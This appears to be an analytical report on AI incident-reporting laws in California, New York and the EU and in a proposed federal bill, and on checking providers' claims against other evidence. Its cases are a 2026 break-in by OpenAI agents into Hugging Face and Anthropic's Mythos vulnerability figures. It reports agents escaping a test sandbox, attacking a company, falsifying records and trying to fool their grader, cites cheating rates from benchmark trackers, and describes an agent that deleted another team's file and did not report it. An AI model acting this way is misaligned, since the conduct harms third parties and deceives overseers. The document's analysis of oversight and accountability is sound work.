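Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's but may be less strict than it looks. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge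 AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the 72 hours start when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company that took a month to decide could still report on time.

Both states require little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The European code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must supply a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, update the report every four weeks, and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. Updates are important because companies' first accounts are often wrong. In California, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", so the rules wouldn't require a company to correct a mistake like the one Microsoft left uncorrected for six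 months.

### The break-in under California's definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list. Three of the four include only incidents that injure someone or cause enormous damage.

| Kind of incident | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, causing death or injury | No known theft or injury |
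| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as an unsupervised cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage | The right kind of attack, but nowhere near enough damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

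A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The second category would have applied only if Hugging Face had lost a large part of its business, and a loss that large would have been obvious without a report.

The fourth category is the only one that could plausibly cover the break-in. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the break-in met any of its conditions, noting that public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators have since found that agents falsified records and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program marking their test. These findings make it much easier to argue that the break-in involved deception, although the investigators found little sign that agents tried to deceive people.

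The exception for tests probably doesn't apply either, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The exception appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests meant to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. Some press accounts made it sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

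Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet because the break-in did limited financial harm and injured nobody. That seems right judging by the damage alone, but the wording concerns what an incident demonstrates about risk. About 700 agents jointly attacking a company without anyone telling them to demonstrates that risk fairly well.

California officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he didn't have the public evidence about falsified records. In September a spokesperson for the office still defended the threshold, saying legislators never meant companies to report every cyber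 incident at an AI firm.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until it has investigated. Officials want reports partly to find this out, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to report anything until it knows the answer.

### The European rules

The EU's definition has a similar problem, though the code partly fixes it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaking into a company counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the definition explicitly excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers.

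OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July. Under the code, which it has signed, it would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, and New York's 72-hour limit on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines for telling officials.

OpenAI might argue that the European duty didn't apply because a provider's obligations begin when it puts a model on the market, and it never released the internal model behind most of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this gap. But the argument doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale. OpenAI would have to argue that a version with fewer safeguards was a different model, and any company that tests its products this way could then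 avoid the duty on the same grounds.

### What OpenAI filed

The only incident report that OpenAI is confirmed to have filed in Europe is about the German wiki that its agents took over. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report on 7 September but did not say when it arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The wiki takeover fits the rules less well than the break-in does, because nobody has shown that the takeover caused serious harm.

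OpenAI may have told European officials about the break-in informally. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of uncertain origin, quotes an unnamed Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had reported incidents "bilaterally before they become public". In the United States, an OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and in August another spokesperson promised that it would share its technical report with "relevant government authorities" (KQ2, 2026). None of this establishes that OpenAI filed a formal incident report on the break-in under any law.

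Outsiders can't easily find out, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and the EU's AI Office doesn't publish them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but it prevents victims from comparing a company's official report with their own records.

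### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the homeland security secretary's order. They would also have to report incidents involving at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or loss of control.

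These thresholds are lower than California's, and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. But developers would have to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so the bill might well exempt the incident its sponsors cited. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, but OpenAI's lawyers would presumably disagree. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-in, so the sponsors didn't write the exemption with it in mind, although they could have changed it before introducing the bill.

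Some exemption for tests makes sense. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in hacking exercises, in 8 to 14% of cases. Without an exemption, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests might have to file around a thousand reports, most of them about behaviour that harmed nobody and that the tests were meant to find. Legislators could avoid this by exempting only events that stay inside the test environment. The accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would then all be reportable, because in each case a model entered somebody else's system.

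The bill was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Letters and subpoenas

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). One category covered internal reviews and "public statements regarding the July 2026 intrusion", which could include drafts of the blog posts that OpenAI later had to correct. They also told OpenAI to stop tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it could show it could run them safely. The letter relied heavily on press reports and OpenAI's own posts, so it isn't independent evidence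 of what happened.

Alabama went further on 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, covering everything from OpenAI's discovery of the break-in to other cases in which its models entered systems without permission. It also has some useful instructions for investigating a self-written account:

- OpenAI must produce earlier versions of every document, including drafts.
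- If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- If OpenAI withholds something as legally privileged, it must still list the date, author and subject.

Alabama could therefore learn that an unpublished finding exists even if it can't read the finding. Its lawyers also gave the dates of the versions of OpenAI's post and Hugging Face's timeline they used, which is a sensible precaution when companies keep editing such documents.

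The subpoena rests only on Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Consumer protection law is awkward for investigating a failed research test, but it suits an investigation into whether a company misled its customers. OpenAI had until 14 September to answer, and no answer appears to be public.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October, a month after opening an investigation. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department had also served a subpoena by early November, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Another subpoena, served on behalf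 of 42 states, dates from June, so it can't have been a response to the break-in.

Letters from members of Congress have had less success. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI for the logs of the break-in, and on 2 September the company described its plans for automated shutdowns but provided no logs. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. OpenAI could refuse because the two representatives had no subpoena. State prosecutors have more power, but they usually keep what they collect confidential until they settle or sue, so their investigations may not help readers for years.

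OpenAI has meanwhile continued to disclose incidents itself. On 30 September it said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, including cases in which the models got past security controls or may have disrupted online services. The investigations may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had promised more disclosures before California served its subpoena.

### False statements to the public and investors

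SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban covers blog posts as well as official filings, so it may matter more to readers of post-mortems than the reporting duty does. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and only large developers face fines. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

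This ban would be hard to apply, for example to OpenAI's July statement that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment." A prosecutor could argue that isolating a hacking model is part of managing catastrophic risk, and that the statement wasn't reasonable because staff had found agents in control of a shared server sixteen days earlier. OpenAI could answer that the statement described the tests' design, or that the people who wrote it didn't know about the server. No prosecutor is known to have brought such a case. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect or incomplete information, but this power doesn't cover what the provider tells the public.

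Securities law has a longer record of punishing misleading accounts of breaches. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed American companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A company with no duty to announce a breach can still break the law by describing it misleadingly.

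In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over how they had disclosed breaches by the hackers behind the 2020 attack on the software firm SolarWinds. Unisys paid $4 million after describing its risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Avaya paid $1 million after telling investors that the hackers had reached a "limited number" of emails, when it knew they had also reached at least 145 shared files. Check Point had described the risk only in generic terms, and Mimecast had left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they reached. Both paid just under $1 million. The four companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

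Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was second-guessing victims over details investors didn't need. They had a point about some of the details, but Unisys did more than leave details out. It described a breach that had already happened as something that might happen, which would have misled almost anyone.

The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself, which it sued along with the company's security chief in 2023. The following July, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about SolarWinds' first disclosures after the attack, but allowed fraud claims over a security statement the company had put on its website years earlier. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The ruling suggests that courts will treat an incomplete notice written within days of an attack more leniently than a standing claim of good security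 that insiders know is false. That distinction seems fair, and it would apply equally well to AI companies.

OpenAI filed for a share offering in June 2026, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). It was not yet listed in August, when Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) called it "IPO-bound". Companies can be liable for misleading investors even before they list, and OpenAI would repeat Unisys's mistake if its prospectus described a break-in by its models as a mere possibility. Securities law is less useful for accidents at the biggest companies. Google could have kept quiet about three break-ins by Gemini without breaking the SEC's rule if they were too small to affect an investor's view of a company worth trillions.

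### Employees who speak up

Employees are sometimes the only people who can contradict a company's account, and SB 53 protects some of them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

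But "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the protections in late amendments. An engineer in another department who noticed agents leaving each other messages might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law. That law wouldn't help much if the incident was alarming but the provider could legally keep it secret.

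SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, even though both have uncovered information OpenAI hadn't made public. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research during their investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Nobody has shown that it fired them for raising concerns, and a company needs to protect secrets. Still, other employees who deal with outside reviewers will probably be more careful about what they share.

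The state investigations are also inconsistent about protecting whistleblowers. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI not to punish anyone for lawful whistleblowing. Less than three weeks later, Alabama, one of the 15, demanded the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Investigators have good reason to want these witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile the list itself, and employees who had complained anonymously or in confidence might not want to be on it. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first and sought names only where it needed them.

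### Whether reporting duties discourage investigation

The strongest objection to mandatory reporting is that companies might avoid finding incidents they would have to report. Each law's deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or decides that it qualifies. Under SB 53's fourth category, a company also has to know that its model was deceptive. The outside investigators needed nearly 1,200 transcripts to discover that OpenAI's agents had falsified records. A company that reads fewer transcripts will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic might have been less willing to search 141,006 test runs if it had expected a fine for each accident it found.

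Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that if a company must share the results of its risk assessments but no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. SB 53 has this weakness. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but they largely decide how thorough those assessments should be.

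Low fines don't remove the incentive to hide accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue expects to lose $20 million in business if news of an accident gets out. A single Californian fine of $1 million wouldn't outweigh that loss, even if the state were certain to discover the concealment. The European maximum would be $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the lost business once the chance of discovery passed about 7%. This calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation if it is caught, and a confidential report may cost it much less than public news. But a large fine for concealing known accidents also gives companies more reason not to look for them, unless the law requires them to look.

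The objection is weaker against a short, confidential notice than against a full post-mortem. Companies already write less down for fear of lawsuits, and abolishing reporting duties wouldn't change that. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop plaintiffs from seeking them. Protecting the reports from use in lawsuits, as US law does for air accident reports, would probably encourage more candour than keeping the reporting threshold high.

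Arnold and Llerena propose a simple early notice, with details to follow after the company deals with the emergency. They would also let regulators investigate and change the list of reportable events. The notice would work best if it depended on facts that outsiders could observe, such as a model entering another organisation's computers without permission. A company couldn't then avoid reporting for long by declining to study its model's motives, because the victim might report the event first. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could use the same channel if legislators widened the definition.

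OpenAI now wants California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's change may be sincere, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, though he was running for Congress on his record when he said so.

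From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. Models from at least four large developers broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If the first summary contains no incidents, that would mainly be evidence that the reporting threshold is too high rather than that the year was safe.

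## How to check a provider's report against other evidence

Companies' incident reports to officials mostly stay confidential, so readers usually have to check a provider's public account against other public evidence. Anyone can take these steps:

1. List the claims that somebody could check, with their dates and numbers.
2. Mark the claims that help the author if readers believe them.
3. Compare dated versions of the report, which exposed several changes in OpenAI's account of the July break-in.
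4. Look for counterpart accounts by victims, customers or suppliers with their own records.
5. Look for records the author doesn't control, such as vulnerability databases, other companies' patches and victims' logs.
6. Find out whether anyone has repeated the result.
7. Read the terms on which outside reviewers worked.
8. Write down what nobody outside the company can verify.

Listing the report's claims first helps because it is easy to find good evidence for something the company never claimed. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview is a useful practice case because Anthropic withheld most of its evidence at the time, and outsiders have since checked some of it.

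### The claim of April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". They also wrote that the model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it was far better than earlier Claude models at turning flaws into working attacks. These claims all made Anthropic's product look exceptional, so they need more checking than the admission that the model couldn't write a working attack for one of the flaws.

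Readers could confirm very little in April. Software makers had not repaired more than 99% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published 15 hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. But as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, a hash doesn't show what is in a file, which "could be empty". Fifteen documents are also too few to confirm thousands of flaws.

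The public CVE list was also inconclusive. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly credited Project Glasswing. This was weak evidence against the claim, because a flaw often gets a public entry only after somebody fixes it.

The figure of "thousands" was partly a forecast. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. They stated this condition openly, but only after presenting the total as a finding.

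### How the count changed

Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its findings on 22 May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) copied its main figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can still check them. Garrity (2026) recorded a later version for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the page again on 2 November.

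| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9%) | 9.8% | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share of reviewed findings judged valid | 90.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

The largest numbers, the counts of candidates, are the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. In May, Anthropic attributed all 23,019 candidates to Mythos Preview, but the November total includes other Claude models' findings, so readers can't use the increase to judge how well Mythos Preview performs.

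Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than the April sample had suggested. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of them valid but agreed that only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. The April rate was 89%, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points on 198 reports, so chance can't explain the fall. The first reports were probably not typical of the rest. Even so, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws from the lower rate, so the claim of "thousands" was probably right.

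Maintainers, the programmers responsible for each piece of software, have given lower severity ratings than Claude. Garrity looked at published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These findings have got furthest through the process, so they may not represent the rest.

Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in late August, while Anthropic's ledger, its list of individual findings, showed 202. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details, which could explain much of the gap. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the ledger in June lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured in April, though Anthropic has since listed it.

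Garrity's other main criticism is weaker. He doubted Anthropic's 91% validity rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and gives the finding a new hash. In November, Anthropic lowered three totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, and it explained the change.

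### What maintainers confirmed and rejected

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's code with Mythos Preview that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

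One project can't settle that, especially curl, which is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and had already received 200 to 300 fixes prompted by other AI tools. Stenberg accepted that the model might do better elsewhere and praised its descriptions of about twenty ordinary bugs.

In a larger test in November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Of the other four, three were not bugs and one got the problem backwards.

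Anthropic's 94% and Stenberg's 11% can both be right. In 41 of the 45 reports (91%), Claude had found something that needed fixing, which is close to the validity rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But Anthropic's reviewers count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer already knows about it or considers it outside the project's security concerns, so a reader who takes "valid" to mean "dangerous" will misread the 94%. The curl reports are weaker evidence about Claude's most serious findings, because Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and Stenberg doesn't know which model produced them.

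Other organisations' reported results are more favourable. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These figures are fairly believable because Mozilla and Cloudflare have their own records and could contradict them. But Anthropic chose whom to quote, and it left out Stenberg's result from eleven days earlier.

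### What the UK institute measured

*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the UK institute AISI could compare Mythos Preview with older models because it had early access and had been running the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly.

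Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten, outperforming OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts for each version, the improvement from three to six could easily be chance.

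GPT-5.5 wasn't far behind Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI found that both models had "substantially exceeded" its estimate that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. The website Live in the Future says AISI measured a 71.4% success rate for GPT-5.5 in attack simulations. Ten attempts can't produce 71.4%, so the figure may come from the expert exercises, where Mythos Preview scored almost the same, at 73%. It's safer to check AISI's own report before repeating the figure.

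AISI's results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, but they aren't direct evidence of how many real flaws it had found. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. By December, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest simulation, an attack on a hardened network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

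### AISLE's test with smaller models

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, tested whether much smaller models could match Mythos Preview. Its paper *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including a small one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Another model recovered the main steps of a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

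AISLE gave small models a much easier task than the one Mythos Preview faced. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received the relevant code, a description of the flaw and hints about what kind of mistake to look for. The test therefore showed that small models could recognise a known flaw when pointed to it, but not that they could find it among thousands of files or turn it into a working attack. Several well-known sceptics, including Schneier, cited AISLE's test, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

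AISLE addressed part of this problem in a second test. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple program that uses small models to scan code without being told where to look. The program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, as well as new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE released the program, and clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran it on about fifty files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run made that result less clear. The testers also knew that a flaw was there, whereas Mythos Preview's users had to decide which alarms deserved attention.

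AISLE has an obvious interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a post by its chief scientist, Fort, is openly promotional, but it relies on public credits that readers can check. AISLE also compared the FreeBSD security notices credited to each company in about a month and found three each, too few to rank them. More usefully, Stenberg independently listed AISLE's tool among those that had helped curl most. This is good evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws, but not that Mythos Preview is ordinary.

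### The reviewers' terms and what remains unverified

Anthropic hired the six outside security firms that check Claude's findings, and it decides what to send them. Its dashboard names the firms, but Anthropic doesn't say there what it pays them or whether they may publish their own results. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

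Academic benchmarks can have sponsors too. In its May update, Anthropic cited two "academic benchmarks", ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that ranked Mythos Preview first. It disclosed only much further down the page that it had supported the development of both. A reader who stopped after the results would have thought the rankings more independent than they were, though Anthropic's support doesn't make them wrong.

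A reviewer can disclose such ties much more fully. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. Getting over a third of its revenue from employees of two companies it may evaluate is still a conflict of interest, but the disclosure lets readers take it into account.

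Outsiders can't check several parts of the Mythos claim. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 37,966 candidates are real or how many came from Mythos Preview. Readers also can't confirm Anthropic's statement in May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company "just says 'trust us'". That was fair about the totals, although the hashes will let readers check individual findings as Anthropic publishes them. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, but Anthropic had published evidence that it found more than older Claude models. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 once each on the same roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused more crashes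 and more severe ones, and it took full control of ten programs, while the older models did so for none. But Anthropic ran the test itself and reported results only for its own models, so the test doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models.

### Incident databases

Readers can use public databases to quickly check whether a company has had similar accidents before and to compare how different outlets described the same accident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news articles. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and on editors to group them by event.

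Both databases depend on somebody making an incident public. They had no public reports of Google's three break-ins of May 2026 until journalists learned of them in September. A company may have many entries because it discloses more than its competitors or attracts more reporters.

An entry that cites twenty articles can still rest on a single company's statement, as most coverage of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report did. Readers should trace each article to whoever held the original records. If all twenty lead to the same blog post, they count as one piece of evidence.

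METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only cases in which agents defied their users, 44 in all. METR scores each case for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. Twenty-five cases involved both. The scores help readers compare cases, but they are METR's judgements, and the list can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

Independent measurement can sometimes replace a provider's claims about its own models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 tests of model behaviour. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free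 up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

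InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places among the 20 models. Only the large gaps between scores are convincing. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The scores of Google's models also vary so much that a ranking of companies would mislead customers.

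Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how Gray Swan decided what counted as cheating. AISI measured cheating with an automated monitor, checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed, and described its results as lower bounds. AISI's tests involved hacking exercises, so its rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

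Cawley (2026) quotes the view that gives the article its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That view may be right, but the tracker measures ordinary tasks and can't confirm it.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests. It runs contests in which people try to break leading companies' models, with $300,000 in prizes in the latest version (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its tracker includes a result for an Nvidia model combined with Cygnet, a Gray Swan product, so on that test the company is evaluating its own product. A note of 2 December also mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test but doesn't explain what Meta contributed.

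Gray Swan has worked with at least one of the companies it ranks. Anthropic published results from a Gray Swan test when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic or any other ranked company pays Gray Swan. The scores show no sign of favouritism, but they couldn't rule it out on their own. A customer choosing between models should read the independence policy linked from the tracker and ask Gray Swan for a list of its clients.

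### What regulators can do that readers cannot

Regulators can examine evidence that companies keep private, where the law gives them the power. In the Mythos case, a regulator could demand Anthropic's list of candidates as it stood on 7 April, along with the logs that record which model found each one. It could then draw a random sample from the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed by November. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that are real to within about five percentage points, and it would avoid the bias that comes from Anthropic's reviewers seeing the most promising findings first.

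A regulator can also order a company to preserve evidence. The order would need to cover the model as well as written records, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that its developer has deleted. It would also need to cover the model's instructions and the software around it, since AISLE's second test suggests that this software can matter as much as the model.

Perhaps most importantly, a regulator can choose the tester. AISI could test Mythos Preview early because Anthropic gave it access, and the six firms reviewed what Anthropic sent them. A tester appointed by a regulator could give Mythos Preview and its competitors the same code and the same budget, and publish the results whichever model did best. It could also test models a company uses only internally. Gray Swan tests models after their release, but OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the July break-in.
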